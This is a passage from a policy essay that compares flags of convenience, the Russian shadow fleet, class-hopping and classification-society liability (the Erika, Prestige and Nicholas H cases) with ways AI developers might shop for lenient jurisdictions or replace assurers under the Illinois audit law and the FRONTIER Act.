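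Lloyd's List calls the worst of the newer registries "flags of deceit", meaning that the state knowingly helps the shadow fleet operate. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's main example is Gabon. In 2018 it authorised Intershipping Services, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to run its registry, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made Gabon's registry the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the more serious problem now is that some small states are unwilling to control their ships, whereas older criticism of flags of convenience assumed they were unable to do so.

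Some shipowners have stopped using real registries. Criminals set up websites that imitate a country's maritime authority and sell forged registration papers. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), found that 113 shadow-fleet vessels sailed under false flags at some point in the first nine months of 2025. They carried 13 percent of the oil that the fleet moved for Russia, worth €4.7 billion. A false flag voids a ship's insurance, which could leave taxpayers in coastal countries to pay for a spill. The most common false flag was that of Malawi, which has no coast or ship registry, according to GTR's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*.

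The number of ships with false flags is still rising worldwide. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, reports that IMO knew of 529 in April 2026 and 587 by late November, and that not all of them belong to the Russian fleet. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that 356 of the 529, or two-thirds, had no classification society. That figure doesn't show how many of them an IACS member had once classed.

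IACS also lost a member over the war. According to the Ukrainian organisation ARCrimea, the association excluded the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in the spring of 2022, and the EU sanctioned the register. Russia has kept the register running, so a tanker can still have a class certificate without satisfying any IACS member.

### What governments did

Governments first put pressure on the registries. In the summer of 2025, Britain and the EU imposed sanctions on Intershipping Services. Comoros stopped private operators from issuing certificates, while Gabon's arrangement with the company appeared unchanged. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports that Comoros and Gambia registered fewer tankers after the sanctions, and that Panama has cut its number of shadow-fleet vessels by nearly two-thirds since May 2025. CREA thinks an accident may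 also have discouraged other countries. In the spring of 2026, a drone hit the gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* and left it drifting in the Mediterranean, showing the trouble such a ship can cause its flag state.

Many of the displaced tankers moved to the Russian registry. CREA counted 107 that had joined it since the start of 2025, 93 of them already under sanctions. More than half of the sanctioned ships had used a false flag between leaving their previous registry and joining Russia's. By September 2026, Russian-flagged ships carried 36 percent of the shadow fleet's delivered oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026).

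The Russian flag makes these tankers easier to identify but harder to stop. Under article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. EU forces used that power on 1 December 2026 to board the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, and confirmed that it was stateless. They can't use it against a tanker that Russia has properly registered. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, calls statelessness the most effective legal argument available to European coastal states.

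Even that argument has limits. In November, EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean, found that its flag was false and let it sail on, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026).

The pressure on registries had some effect on trade. Chinese companies shipped 24.7 million barrels from Russian ports in January 2026 and 20.2 million in June, and companies from the United Arab Emirates also cut back. Lin (2026), in *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat*, links these cuts to the registries' stricter policies. Russian operators made up part of the difference. Stricter registries therefore drove some operators out of the business and pushed others towards a government that wanted the oil shipped.

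IMO adopted new guidelines on ship registration in April 2026, covering checks on applicants and records of ownership. They should help a registry that wants to keep fraudsters out, but they can't make an unwilling state enforce anything. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that other states refuse to recognise a flag of deceit, which would let them act against its ships. The *Saiga* judgment is an obstacle to this, although he argues that the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the flag state's exclusive authority. Someone would also have to prove that a flag state was unwilling rather than careless.

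### What would count as a flag in AI

A ship's flag determines which government is responsible for it and, on the high seas, keeps most other governments from interfering. AI has no equivalent of the high seas, because a model's users are always in some country, whose government can regulate what companies offer them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever those companies are based. A developer might still look for a lenient jurisdiction in three ways.

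| Possible flag | How a developer would change it | What it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| The company's legal home | Reincorporate, or create a new parent company | Rules that apply only to companies incorporated there |
| The place where it trains models | Build or rent data centres elsewhere | Rules on training and on models used inside the company |
| The state that licenses its assurer | Hire an assurer licensed by another state | A demanding assessment, if others accept the easier one |

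Changing a company's legal home is the closest equivalent to reflagging, since both are mostly paperwork. Some open registries promise to register a ship in less than a day. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware while operating elsewhere, but that choice mainly affects relations between directors and shareholders. A Delaware company that sells a product in California still has to obey California's safety laws. A new legal home would help a developer escape safety rules only if lawmakers had tied those rules to where a company is incorporated.

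The place of training matters more, especially for models that a company uses only internally. These models have no outside customers whose governments could set conditions on their sale. If a developer trained a model in a country with no rules and used it there for research, that country might be the only one with clear authority to inspect it. Apollo Research warns that some of the worst risks arise before release, so this gap is serious.

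Moving AI training to another jurisdiction would cost far more than reflagging a ship. A reflagged ship can carry the same cargo on the same route. A developer that moved its training would need buildings, a large supply of electricity and specialised chips, and would have to persuade its researchers to move too or manage the work remotely. A company that had already spent billions of dollars on all this wouldn't abandon it to avoid one audit.

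These costs are less of an obstacle for a company that is growing quickly. If a developer doubles its computing capacity every year and builds all the new capacity in a lenient country, only an eighth of the total is in the original country after three years, even if the developer closes no data centres. It could also rent capacity abroad. A finished model is a set of files, which is much easier to move than the machines that produced it, so a developer could train a model under strict rules and run it elsewhere.

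An AI developer can threaten to leave a jurisdiction even if moving would be expensive. Norway and its neighbours loosened their rules to keep shipowners at home, and a government that wants the jobs and tax revenue from data centres may do the same for AI developers. Legislators would find it hard to tell a bluff from a real plan, particularly when a developer threatens to build its next data centre elsewhere rather than move its existing ones.

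Russia's role in the shadow fleet is a more worrying precedent than a small country that sells lenient rules for a fee. Russia needs the oil revenue, so it registers tankers that other countries reject. A powerful government that considered its AI developers vital to national security might likewise shield them from foreign inspectors, and the developers wouldn't have to move. A small country is probably a lesser danger because it would struggle to supply the electricity and chips that AI developers need.

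### Rival licences and federal pre-emption

A licence for AI assurers would work most like a flag if several states issued one. Suppose State A licenses only assurers that test a developer's internal models, while State B licenses assurers that only read the developer's documents. A developer in State A could hire an assurer licensed in State B. That licence would not count if State A's law required an assessment by an assurer licensed there. But if State A recognised State B's licences, or if an insurer asked only for a report from "a licensed assurer", the cheaper assessment would be enough. Assurers would then also have a reason to get licensed in State B.

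State B might welcome them. If it funded its licensing office from the assurers' fees, it would face the same temptation to be lenient as a ship registry funded by tonnage fees. The sums would be small for an American state, but they might still matter to the officials whose jobs depended on them.

Existing state laws give developers and auditors little reason to seek out a lenient state. A developer that dislikes California's criteria for IVOs can choose not to hire one. Illinois has no body that approves auditors, so a licence from a lenient state would not improve an auditor's legal standing there. Seeking out lenient states would become a problem if states required licensed assessments and accepted one another's licences without checking how they were granted.

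DeSombre's account of shipping suggests that a state with many customers could counter lenient licensing by accepting an outside licence only if the issuing state's criteria were as strict as its own. Developers want to sell in California more than they want an easy licence from a small state, so California could raise standards elsewhere by rejecting weak licences. Its officials would also have to examine how other states supervise their assurers, because two states can publish the same criteria and enforce them very differently.

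Congress could end the competition between states, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. The effect of this "pre-emption" would depend on what Congress put in their place. If Congress required a single federal licence and allowed no state licences, a developer could not look for an easier one elsewhere in the United States. But every state would then depend on one federal office. If that office became lax, California could not impose stricter requirements, whereas a port can detain a ship whose flag state has failed to act.

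A federal minimum that states could exceed would prevent a race to the bottom without that risk, though developers might have to satisfy several sets of rules. The worst outcome for assurance would be a federal law that overrode state requirements and created no licence of its own. Developers would then get the leniency that shipowners get from the laxest registry, and they would not have to change jurisdiction to get it.

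Even if the federal government licensed IVOs strictly, a developer could still choose among the licensed ones, just as a shipowner who stays under the Liberian flag can choose among the classification societies that Liberia recognises.

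## Class-hopping and the choice of a lenient certifier

Class-hopping means replacing a ship's classification society, and so the surveyor who examines its steel, to avoid repairs, a bad finding or closer inspection. It differs from reflagging, which changes the government responsible for the ship, and an owner can do either without the other. According to Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet*, 36 percent of the vessels sanctioned in 2025 have already changed flag, and the average wait before the first change fell from 85 days to 45. Changing classification society would not have helped those owners with their legal trouble.

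Many owners change class for legitimate reasons. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) notes in its *Transfer of Class FAQs* that a ship usually stays with one society for life, but that many owners switch when they take delivery of a ship or buy one second-hand. An owner may also want one society for a whole fleet, or faster service in a particular port. ABS has streamlined its transfer procedure and charges incoming ships only for surveys that count towards their regular programme. A society that wants new clients has good reason to make switching easy, which helps evasive owners as well as honest ones.

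Class-hopping differs from an ordinary change of supplier only in the owner's motive, which outsiders can't see. Suppose a society gives an owner until June to renew $500,000 of plating, and in May the owner moves to a rival. If the rival orders the same work, the owner has gained nothing and probably had another reason to move. If the rival accepts a $50,000 patch, it may be lenient, or the first society may have asked for too much. An insurer who sees only the new certificate can't tell which, because that would require comparing both societies' measurements of the same plates.

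### The *Erika*

The best-known suspected case is the *Erika*, a tanker built in Japan in 1975. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*, published during the clean-up after the ship sank, said it was too easy to "class-hop" and noted that four societies had classed the ship. CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, from the French commission that investigated the sinking, records that over its life the ship had eight names, three open-registry flags, four managers and four classification societies, all members of IACS.

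The ship had four classification societies in 24 years, which is not damning in itself. Japan's ClassNK classed it until 1980, when the ship moved to ABS under a new owner and manager. Bureau Veritas took over in 1993 and the Italian society RINA in 1998. The ship flew the Maltese flag throughout the 1990s, so reflagging did not cause either of the last two changes.

Bureau Veritas's earlier findings make the move to RINA look more suspicious. In April 1997 its surveyor judged the No. 2 side ballast tanks unacceptable. These tanks, filled with seawater when the ship needed extra weight, had once carried cargo and had no protective coating. Some of the steel had lost up to 19 percent of its thickness, and the worst frames needed replacing.

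In February 1998 RINA inspected the *Erika* for two days in Turkey, ahead of a possible transfer. Its report was harsher than Bureau Veritas's. The deck plating had lost between 18 and 68 percent of its thickness and had holes in it, and frames in the No. 2 tanks had cracked. RINA would not accept the ship without major repairs, and in March the manager dropped the plan to change class.

The Bureau Veritas certificate expired on 4 June, but the society granted a short extension so that the empty ship could reach a repair yard in Montenegro. RINA took over there on 24 June, began the five-yearly special survey and later gave the ship its highest class. A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of that size. In the No. 2 tanks, the structure supporting the deck had lost 23 to 27 percent of its thickness at most frames. The loss was only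 9 to 11 percent at the frames that Bureau Veritas had wanted replaced, probably because the steel there was newer.

The next annual survey was due by 15 November 1999. RINA examined the engine in August but did not inspect the ballast tanks until 22 to 24 November, a week late. The surveyor noticed that beams under the deck had thinned but did not measure them, and RINA gave the owners until January to have them measured. An inspection report for Exxon from the same week records that the surveyor had found nothing unusual. A contractor came aboard at the next port but postponed the measurements, and nobody attempted them at the two ports after that.

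On 11 December the *Erika* was crossing the Bay of Biscay in heavy weather, carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, when its structure began to fail. It broke in two the next day. The French navy rescued the whole crew, but the oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coast.

Experts appointed by the French courts concluded that corrosion in the No. 2 tanks had made the loss of the Erika inevitable. According to ITIC's *ERIKA* (2024), a case summary from a marine insurer, they thought that the corrosion far exceeded what a classification society should accept and that RINA should have detected it in its 1999 surveys. The official French investigation described the hull as a "patchwork of metal sheets of different thickness and varied quality", according to MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000).

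After its own investigation, RINA instead blamed a crack low in the hull that people had misjudged and mishandled for 18 hours, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a crack can spread more easily through thin steel. But the crew's handling of a crack would not explain why the surveyor had left visibly thinned beams unmeasured three weeks earlier.

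It is unclear whether the owners were class-hopping. They turned to RINA within a year of an expensive finding by Bureau Veritas, but RINA refused the ship at first and listed more defects. The ship's last manager was Italian and took over at about the time of the transfer, so the manager may have preferred an Italian society. If the court's experts were right, the owners had a lenient surveyor in 1999, whether or not they had looked for one.

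Oil companies inspected the *Erika* seven times in its last 13 months but had little chance of noticing problems in the structure of its ballast tanks, because none of their inspectors examined it. They relied on class records and what the ship's masters told them. BP's inspector did notice the 26 percent loss of thickness in the 1998 measurements, and BP refused to approve the ship until the owners corrected a list of defects.

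### Evidence from 7,500 ships

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping*, looked for a wider pattern in six years of port inspections covering 7,500 vessels. Port officers consider a ship's flag and classification society when deciding which ships to board, so an owner might change either one to be inspected less often.

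Cariou and Wolff found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and class, and so were ships that had changed them before. They used a bivariate probit model, which estimates the chances of two yes-or-no events together, here a change of flag and a change of class. The sale of a ship often prompts both changes, and a joint model, unlike two separate ones, allows for unmeasured causes that affect both.

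We would expect this if owners changed societies to avoid inspection, but it doesn't prove that they do. Owners often sell ships that are wearing out, and the buyer may switch to a society it already knows. A strict society may also force out a ship whose owner won't pay for repairs. That ship would look like a class-hopper in the data, even though the society had done its job. A ship that changes societies repeatedly may just have been sold often.

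Cariou and Wolff also propose that owners change societies to reduce port inspections, which is a different motive from seeking leniency. Such an owner would probably choose a society that port officers trust, and that society may be stricter than the old one. A more direct test for leniency would compare the repairs that the old and new societies ordered on the same ship just before and after each move. If the new societies regularly required less work, leniency would be the likely reason for moving.

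### What a society must do before taking over a ship

IACS has tried to make class-hopping unprofitable without having to prove anyone's motive. The *Erika* case added to the pressure to do so. MarineLink reported that RINA had not gathered information on the tanker's sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems, and that society officials wanted inspectors to share everything they knew whenever a ship changed class.

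IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets out how a transfer works:

1. The owner applies in writing and authorises the new society to obtain the ship's status from the old one. The new society has two working days to contact the old one, which has another two to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class.
2. The overdue surveys and repairs must be finished before the new society issues even an interim certificate. If the ship is 15 or older, the old society has to see to them. On a younger ship the new society can do so, following the old society's specifications.
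3. The new society carries out its own entry survey, even if the ship's records are up to date.
4. The flag state has three working days to give instructions before the new society issues a certificate.
5. The old society makes its survey records available within a month, including the thickness measurements from the last special survey.

The rule for ships 15 years or older removes much of the benefit of class-hopping. An owner can't avoid an overdue repair by finding a more lenient surveyor, because the society that ordered the repair also has to approve it. The entry survey also becomes more demanding as the ship ages.

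| Age of ship | Minimum entry survey of the hull |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Annual survey |
| 5 to 10 years | Annual survey and a sample of the ballast spaces |
| 10 to 20 years | Annual survey and a sample of ballast and cargo spaces; from 15 years, most tankers and bulk carriers need an intermediate or special survey |
| 20 years or more | Special survey |

IACS attributes the flag state's three days to a 2009 EU regulation, along with a duty to tell the old society when the transfer will become final. The European Commission also complained that fire-control plans and other essential drawings for passenger ships sometimes went missing after a transfer. According to IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025), owners have had to supply these drawings since January 2026. Exxon's inspector found a similar problem with the *Erika*, which still lacked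 drawings required for the transfer seventeen months after it moved to RINA.

The procedure is strict only about work that is already overdue. If a repair is due in June and the owner switches societies in May, the June deadline still applies, but the new society decides whether the repair is good enough. An owner who expects trouble is therefore better off switching early. IACS has partly closed this gap by requiring the old society to warn the new one about conditions that may result from surveys whose reports have not yet arrived.

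These rules might not have saved the *Erika*. They would have required a special survey when the 23-year-old tanker entered its new class, and RINA did carry one out. Bureau Veritas would have had to hand over its records, but RINA had already seen worse corrosion itself. A transfer rule can ensure that the new surveyor knows what the old one knew, but not that the new surveyor acts on it.

### Ships that leave the scheme

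The transfer procedure binds only societies whose compliance with IACS's quality scheme is subject to outside verification, which include IACS members and some others. IACS has a separate procedure for ships that arrive from societies outside the scheme, but IACS has no power over an outside society that accepts a ship from an IACS member. Such a society could issue a certificate without asking for the old records, requiring overdue repairs or inspecting the hull. The old society's duties to cooperate also end six months after it withdraws class.

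A flag state can close this gap for its own ships. IMO's *Guidelines for Administrations to ensure the adequacy of transfer of class-related matters* (2005) invite governments to apply nearly the same steps to every organisation they recognise, whether or not it belongs to IACS. They are stricter in one respect, because the new organisation must carry out a full renewal or initial survey unless the old one agrees to something less. The flag state settles any dispute that the two organisations can't resolve. But the guidelines are not binding, and a registry that depends on old ships for its income has little reason to adopt them.

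An owner who leaves the scheme may pay more for insurance and lose charterers who insist on an IACS member, but the owners of shadow-fleet tankers have already lost those customers.

### Dismissing an AI assurer

An AI developer that disliked its assurer's findings could also look for another. Neither of the two American texts that require outside assessment contains a rule on transfers between assurers.

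Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit provisions of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They restrict financial ties and fees much as the FRONTIER Act would, but they do not limit a developer's power to dismiss its auditor, require it to give a reason for changing auditors, or require the old auditor to brief the new one. The developer's duty to publish begins only when it receives the audit report, so if it dismissed the auditor the day before delivery, it would have nothing to publish.

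A new auditor in Illinois should still be able to read last year's audit report, because the act entitles auditors to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under it. This right does not cover an unfinished report, which was never published.

The FRONTIER Act has the same omissions in its sections on compliance auditors and on independent verification organizations (IVOs). The U.S. House text does not say how or when a very large developer may end its contract with an IVO. A new IVO could use its right to records to demand its predecessor's draft, but only if it suspected the draft existed.

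### One adverse draft under two sets of rules

Suppose a very large developer retains IVO A on 1 January, and A's first report is due by 1 July. On 1 June, A sends the developer a draft in which it concludes that the safeguards on a model used inside the company are inadequate and recommends restricting the model until the developer fixes them. The developer dismisses A on 5 June and retains IVO B the same day.

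Under the bill as written, the government might hear nothing about the draft. A has not submitted a report, so the Under Secretary has none and the developer has nothing to publish. A's duty to refer imminent catastrophic risks may not apply, because safeguards can be inadequate without making a catastrophe imminent. A also has no earlier favourable finding to correct, because this is its first assessment.

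The developer has had an IVO every day, so it hasn't broken the duty to retain one. The bill does not say whether a replacement inherits its predecessor's six-month deadline. If the six months start again, B's first report is due on 5 December, 11 months after A began work. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, but would need to know of a reason for it. A might be reluctant to report one, because the developer can impose confidentiality terms and future clients may avoid an IVO that reports on past clients.

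Suppose the IACS procedure applied, with the Under Secretary in place of the flag state. The developer would have to authorise A to share its findings before B could take over. B would have two working days to contact A, and A would have two more to reply. A would list any open recommendations and warn B that A's unfinished report was likely to add more. The Under Secretary would have three working days to give instructions before B issued any favourable opinion, and B would have to examine the developer's safeguards itself. A would have handed over its evidence by about 5 July.

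B could still decide that A was wrong, as RINA might have done with the records of Bureau Veritas. But a false approval would be riskier for B, because B could no longer claim ignorance and investigators could compare the two sets of findings if the model later caused harm.

If Congress copied the IACS rule directly, the developer would not have to act on A's recommendations before B took over, because they were only in draft and none was overdue. Congress could fix this by requiring a dismissed IVO to finish its report and send it to the government by the original deadline. The Under Secretary would then have A's findings by 1 July, and the developer would gain little by dismissing A in June.

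Developers could object that this gives a bad assurer too much power. A may have tested the wrong version of the model or misunderstood the safeguards, and its report could damage a developer that had rightly lost confidence in A. A transfer rule wouldn't force the developer to keep A, though, and B could explain the mistake in its own report. The Under Secretary could settle disputes between A and B, as IMO's guidelines ask flag states to do. An honest developer would lose a few working days and pay for some duplicated work.

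Congress might not need to amend the bill for most of this. The Under Secretary could make any rules reasonably necessary for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and a transfer procedure would probably qualify. The procedure would bind every IVO that a very large developer could lawfully hire, so the developer could not avoid it by choosing an IVO outside the scheme, as a shipowner can with classification societies. But the power does not cover the bill's compliance auditors, who need no licence. A developer could still replace an auditor after an adverse draft, and the new auditor might never learn why.

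## Limits on the certifier's liability

A classification society would have a stronger reason to refuse an unsafe ship if the people harmed could make it pay for the damage. Societies have seldom had to pay, because four legal shields protect them:

- contract terms can cap what the shipowner may claim;
- courts often hold that a society owes no duty of care to outsiders, such as cargo owners and coastal states;
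- a society that acts for a flag state may claim the state's immunity;
- international conventions direct claims for oil pollution to the shipowner.

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) a shield of their own, which is broader than most of these.

### The owner of the *Sundancer*

Contract terms matter most when the shipowner sues. A society might, for example, cap its liability at ten times its fee. The cap would bind the shipowner who signed the contract but not a cargo owner who was not a party to it.

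In the leading American case, *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit protected the society without relying on a liability cap. The ship was a car ferry that its owner had converted into a cruise ship for more than 700 passengers. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) charged $85,000 to survey and certify it. The ship hit a rock off British Columbia on 29 June 1984, about two weeks after ABS certified it.

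The *Sundancer* should have survived the flooding of any two of its 13 watertight compartments, and at first only two flooded. But water spread through two holes in an internal wall and through waste-water pipes that lacked valves, and the ship sank at a pier. ABS had reported neither defect. The owner sought $264 million from ABS, about 3,100 times its fee.

The court considered the statutory certificates and the class certificate separately. ABS had issued the statutory ones for the Bahamas, whose law protects people who do such work in good faith. No statute protected ABS for the class certificate, but the court held that an owner can't treat class as a guarantee that its own ship is sound. It reasoned that such a small fee could not have been meant to cover so large a risk. The owner had also controlled the conversion, and could not delegate its duty to provide a seaworthy ship. The court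 compared the owner to a truck owner who neglects his brakes and then sues the inspection service that passed them.

The comparison of fee and damages is the weaker reason. Most inspectors charge far less than a mistake could cost, and they would charge more if they expected to pay for their mistakes. The low fee may therefore be a result of the limit on liability as much as a reason for it. A dissenting judge in a later case, *International Ore and Fertilizer Corp v SGS Control Services Inc* (1994), read *Sundance* as mainly a decision about causation, with the fee as an additional ground.

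The owner's control of the ship is a better reason to limit the certifier's liability, but it defeats only the owner's claim. The Second Circuit distinguished the owner from outsiders who are harmed after relying on a certificate, citing an old New York case in which a buyer of beans recovered his loss from the weigher the seller had chosen.

### The cargo on the *Nicholas H*

Two years later, in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a claim by outsiders. In February 1986 the bulk carrier *Nicholas H* was sailing from South America to Italy when its hull cracked. A surveyor for the Japanese society NKK, now ClassNK, met the ship at Puerto Rico and recommended permanent repairs. The owner objected because the ship would have had to unload and enter dry dock. On 2 March the surveyor changed his mind and let it sail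 with temporary repairs. The welding cracked the next day, and the ship sank on 9 March, though everyone on board survived.

The cargo of lead and zinc was worth more than $6 million, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases. Its owners settled with the shipowner for about $500,000, the most the law required the shipowner to pay. They sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million.

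For the appeal, the judges assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the loss. The cargo owners still had to show that NKK owed them a duty of care. English law recognises such a duty only if the harm is foreseeable, the relationship between the parties is close enough, and the duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Four of the five judges held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty on NKK.

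Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, noted that shipowners and cargo owners divide their risks under international rules that limit what the shipowner pays, and that both buy insurance on that basis. He reasoned that if societies had to compensate cargo owners, they would raise their fees or make shipowners reimburse them, so shipowners would end up paying more than the rules were meant to require. He also thought that NKK, a non-profit body working for safety at sea, might become defensive and refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

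Lord Lloyd dissented because he saw no reason to treat a surveyor who gives careless advice differently from a ship repairer who carelessly lets water into the hold. The repairer must compensate the cargo owners whatever their contract with the shipowner says. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the *Nicholas H*, but it would not have sailed if he had kept to his first recommendation. Lord Lloyd also pointed out that nobody had given the court evidence about the cost of insurance. He gave little weight to the fact that no claim in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) had ever succeeded against a society, since courts had allowed new kinds of claim before.

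The dissent is more persuasive on these facts. The surveyor knew the cargo was on board and changed his recommendation after the owner objected to the cost. The majority's ruling removed one financial reason for NKK to help its surveyors resist that pressure. Lord Steyn's best point was that courts would struggle to confine the duty to emergencies, and that NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. Lord Lloyd thought courts could draw a clear line between a survey of a damaged, loaded ship and a routine periodic one.

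An injured person might have a stronger claim against a certifier than a cargo owner would. *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* (De Bruyne, 2019) discusses a 1998 English case about a private body that inspected aircraft for the Civil Aviation Authority, in which the court set aside the kind of policy arguments that had persuaded Lord Steyn. But in 2004 the Dutch supreme court rejected a claim for property damage after a certified vessel with a corroded bottom capsized and damaged a dredging installation. It held that the inspection rules existed to promote safety in general, not to protect the installation's owner from financial loss.

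### Spain and the *Prestige*

The *Prestige*, an oil tanker that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed since its launch in 1976, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 64,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion. In *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (S.D.N.Y. 2010), the federal trial court noted that Spain had neither read the ship's certificates nor communicated with ABS before the accident. ABS had also stated in the class certificate that it made its promises only to the owner or client. The judge held that ABS owed Spain no duty, not even a duty to avoid recklessness.

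On appeal to the Second Circuit in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), Spain conceded that societies should be exempt from ordinary negligence claims and argued only that ABS had been reckless. The court assumed that ABS had a duty to avoid recklessness, without deciding whether a society owes outsiders any duty, and held that Spain's evidence was too weak to go to trial.

Much of the evidence concerned what ABS knew about ageing tankers:

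- After the *Erika* sank in 1999, ABS called for immediate changes to the survey rules of all the leading societies. Some of them might have affected the last major survey of the *Prestige*, in 2001. The other societies did not agree in time, and ABS did not adopt the changes alone.
- ABS announced a review of the 900 ships in its class that were more than 20 years old, but never carried it out in any meaningful way.
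- In October 2001 ABS concluded that surveyors should carefully inspect the ballast tanks of certain older tankers every year. It had not put this into effect when it surveyed the *Prestige* the following May.
- An ABS subsidiary had used a computer model to predict where two nearly identical tankers would weaken. ABS did not give the results to the surveyors of the *Prestige*.

Spain also said that a former captain of the *Prestige* had faxed ABS a warning three months before the accident. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the fax went to the subsidiary. The court found no basis for assuming that ABS's decision-makers knew its contents.

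The best defence of the ruling is that a proposal for a better rule doesn't prove the existing one is reckless. If it did, societies might stop proposing improvements. But the ruling also lets a society wait for its competitors before adopting a rule it considers urgent. It has a commercial reason to wait, because shipowners can move to a society with easier surveys. Liability for the delay would give it a reason to act before its competitors do.

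### Conventions that direct claims to the shipowner

Spain might have had less trouble recovering from the tanker's owner. Under the international convention on civil liability for oil pollution, the owner must carry insurance and must pay even if nobody was at fault, but only up to a limit. A separate fund, which oil importers finance, provides additional compensation. In return, victims lose the right to sue several other parties, including people who perform services for the ship, unless those parties caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Lawyers disagree about whether this protection covers classification societies.

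For the *Prestige*, the owner's insurance and the fund together could provide only about €171 million. Spain therefore had good reason to seek another defendant, and to seek one in the United States, which has not joined the convention. Conflict of Laws' *ABS not responsible for the Prestige disaster* explains that only courts in member states apply the convention's rules. The New York trial court still dismissed the suit at first because of the convention, according to The SandBar. The appeals court set that decision aside in 2009.

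In 2012 France's Court of Cassation upheld the criminal conviction of RINA, the last classification society of the tanker *Erika*, for pollution. It also held RINA liable, together with others, for damages of about €200 million. The convention did not protect RINA because the court considered RINA's conduct reckless. In the same year, an American court left open whether a classification society can ever be liable for recklessness.

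### Acting for a flag state

International law generally prevents one country's courts from judging another country's official acts. A society that issues statutory certificates for a flag state can argue that it shares the state's immunity. The International Maritime Organization's model agreement between states and societies supports this argument by entitling the society to the same legal defences as the state.

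RINA claimed sovereign immunity after the *Erika* sank, because it had issued a safety certificate for Malta. De Bruyne traces how the French courts responded. The trial court rejected the claim in 2008 because RINA had surveyed the tanker in the shipowner's interest. In 2010 the court of appeal thought that immunity covered statutory certificates and seemed willing to extend it to classification, since safety conventions refer to class rules. But it held that RINA had given up its immunity by taking part in the proceedings. The Court of Cassation agreed in 2012 and did not decide whether RINA would otherwise have been immune.

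France sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) over oil from the tanker *Prestige* that reached French beaches. ABS claimed immunity because it had certified the tanker for the Bahamas. In April 2019, the French Court of Cassation held that classification is separable from statutory certification for a state, and that only the statutory work can give a private company immunity. ABS therefore couldn't use its role for the Bahamas to block a claim about its classification of the tanker.

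Italian courts dealt with a similar claim over the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry that caught fire and sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA had classed the ferry and also certified it for Panama. An association of victims' families sought $132 million, but in 2012 a court in Genoa accepted RINA's immunity. The court considered the distinction between class and statutory work arbitrary, because a ship can't sail without a class certificate.

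Another group of relatives and survivors sued in Genoa, and the court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance. In *LG and Others v Rina* (2020), the EU court held that a society acting for a state has immunity only if it used public powers, which go beyond those of an ordinary private business. RINA had checked the ferry against rules set by others, for a fee under a commercial contract, and this did not appear to involve such powers. The EU court left the final decision to the judges in Genoa.

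Unlike government surveyors, classification societies compete for shipowners' business. This weakens the argument for immunity, which is that a state could not fairly be sued abroad for surveying its own ships, so a society that does the same work should have the same protection. A society that is paid by the owner and can also claim a state's immunity has a commercial reason to be lenient without the legal risk that private companies normally face. The EU court's approach largely avoids this problem, although it binds only courts in the EU.

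### What European law requires

No international convention deals specifically with the liability of classification societies. In 1992 the Comité Maritime International, a body that works to harmonise shipping law, set up a group to study societies' duties and liability. The group decided at its first session not to discuss how to regulate the societies' civil liability.

EU Directive 2009/15 lets a member state recover money from a classification society when a court has held the state liable for an accident and the society, acting on the state's behalf, helped to cause the harm.

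| What the society did | What the state can recover |
|---|---|
| Acted wilfully or with gross negligence | Compensation without a limit |
| Caused death or injury through negligence or recklessness | Compensation that the state may cap, at no less than €4 million |
| Damaged property through negligence or recklessness | Compensation that the state may cap, at no less than €2 million |

If a negligent survey leads to deaths and a court orders the flag state to pay €50 million, a state that has capped the society's liability at €4 million leaves taxpayers to pay the other €46 million. The directive gives victims no right to sue the society. De Bruyne also criticises the directive's undefined terms. The directive limits liability for recklessness but not for gross negligence, although lawyers usually consider recklessness at least as serious.

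### Are the arguments for limits convincing?

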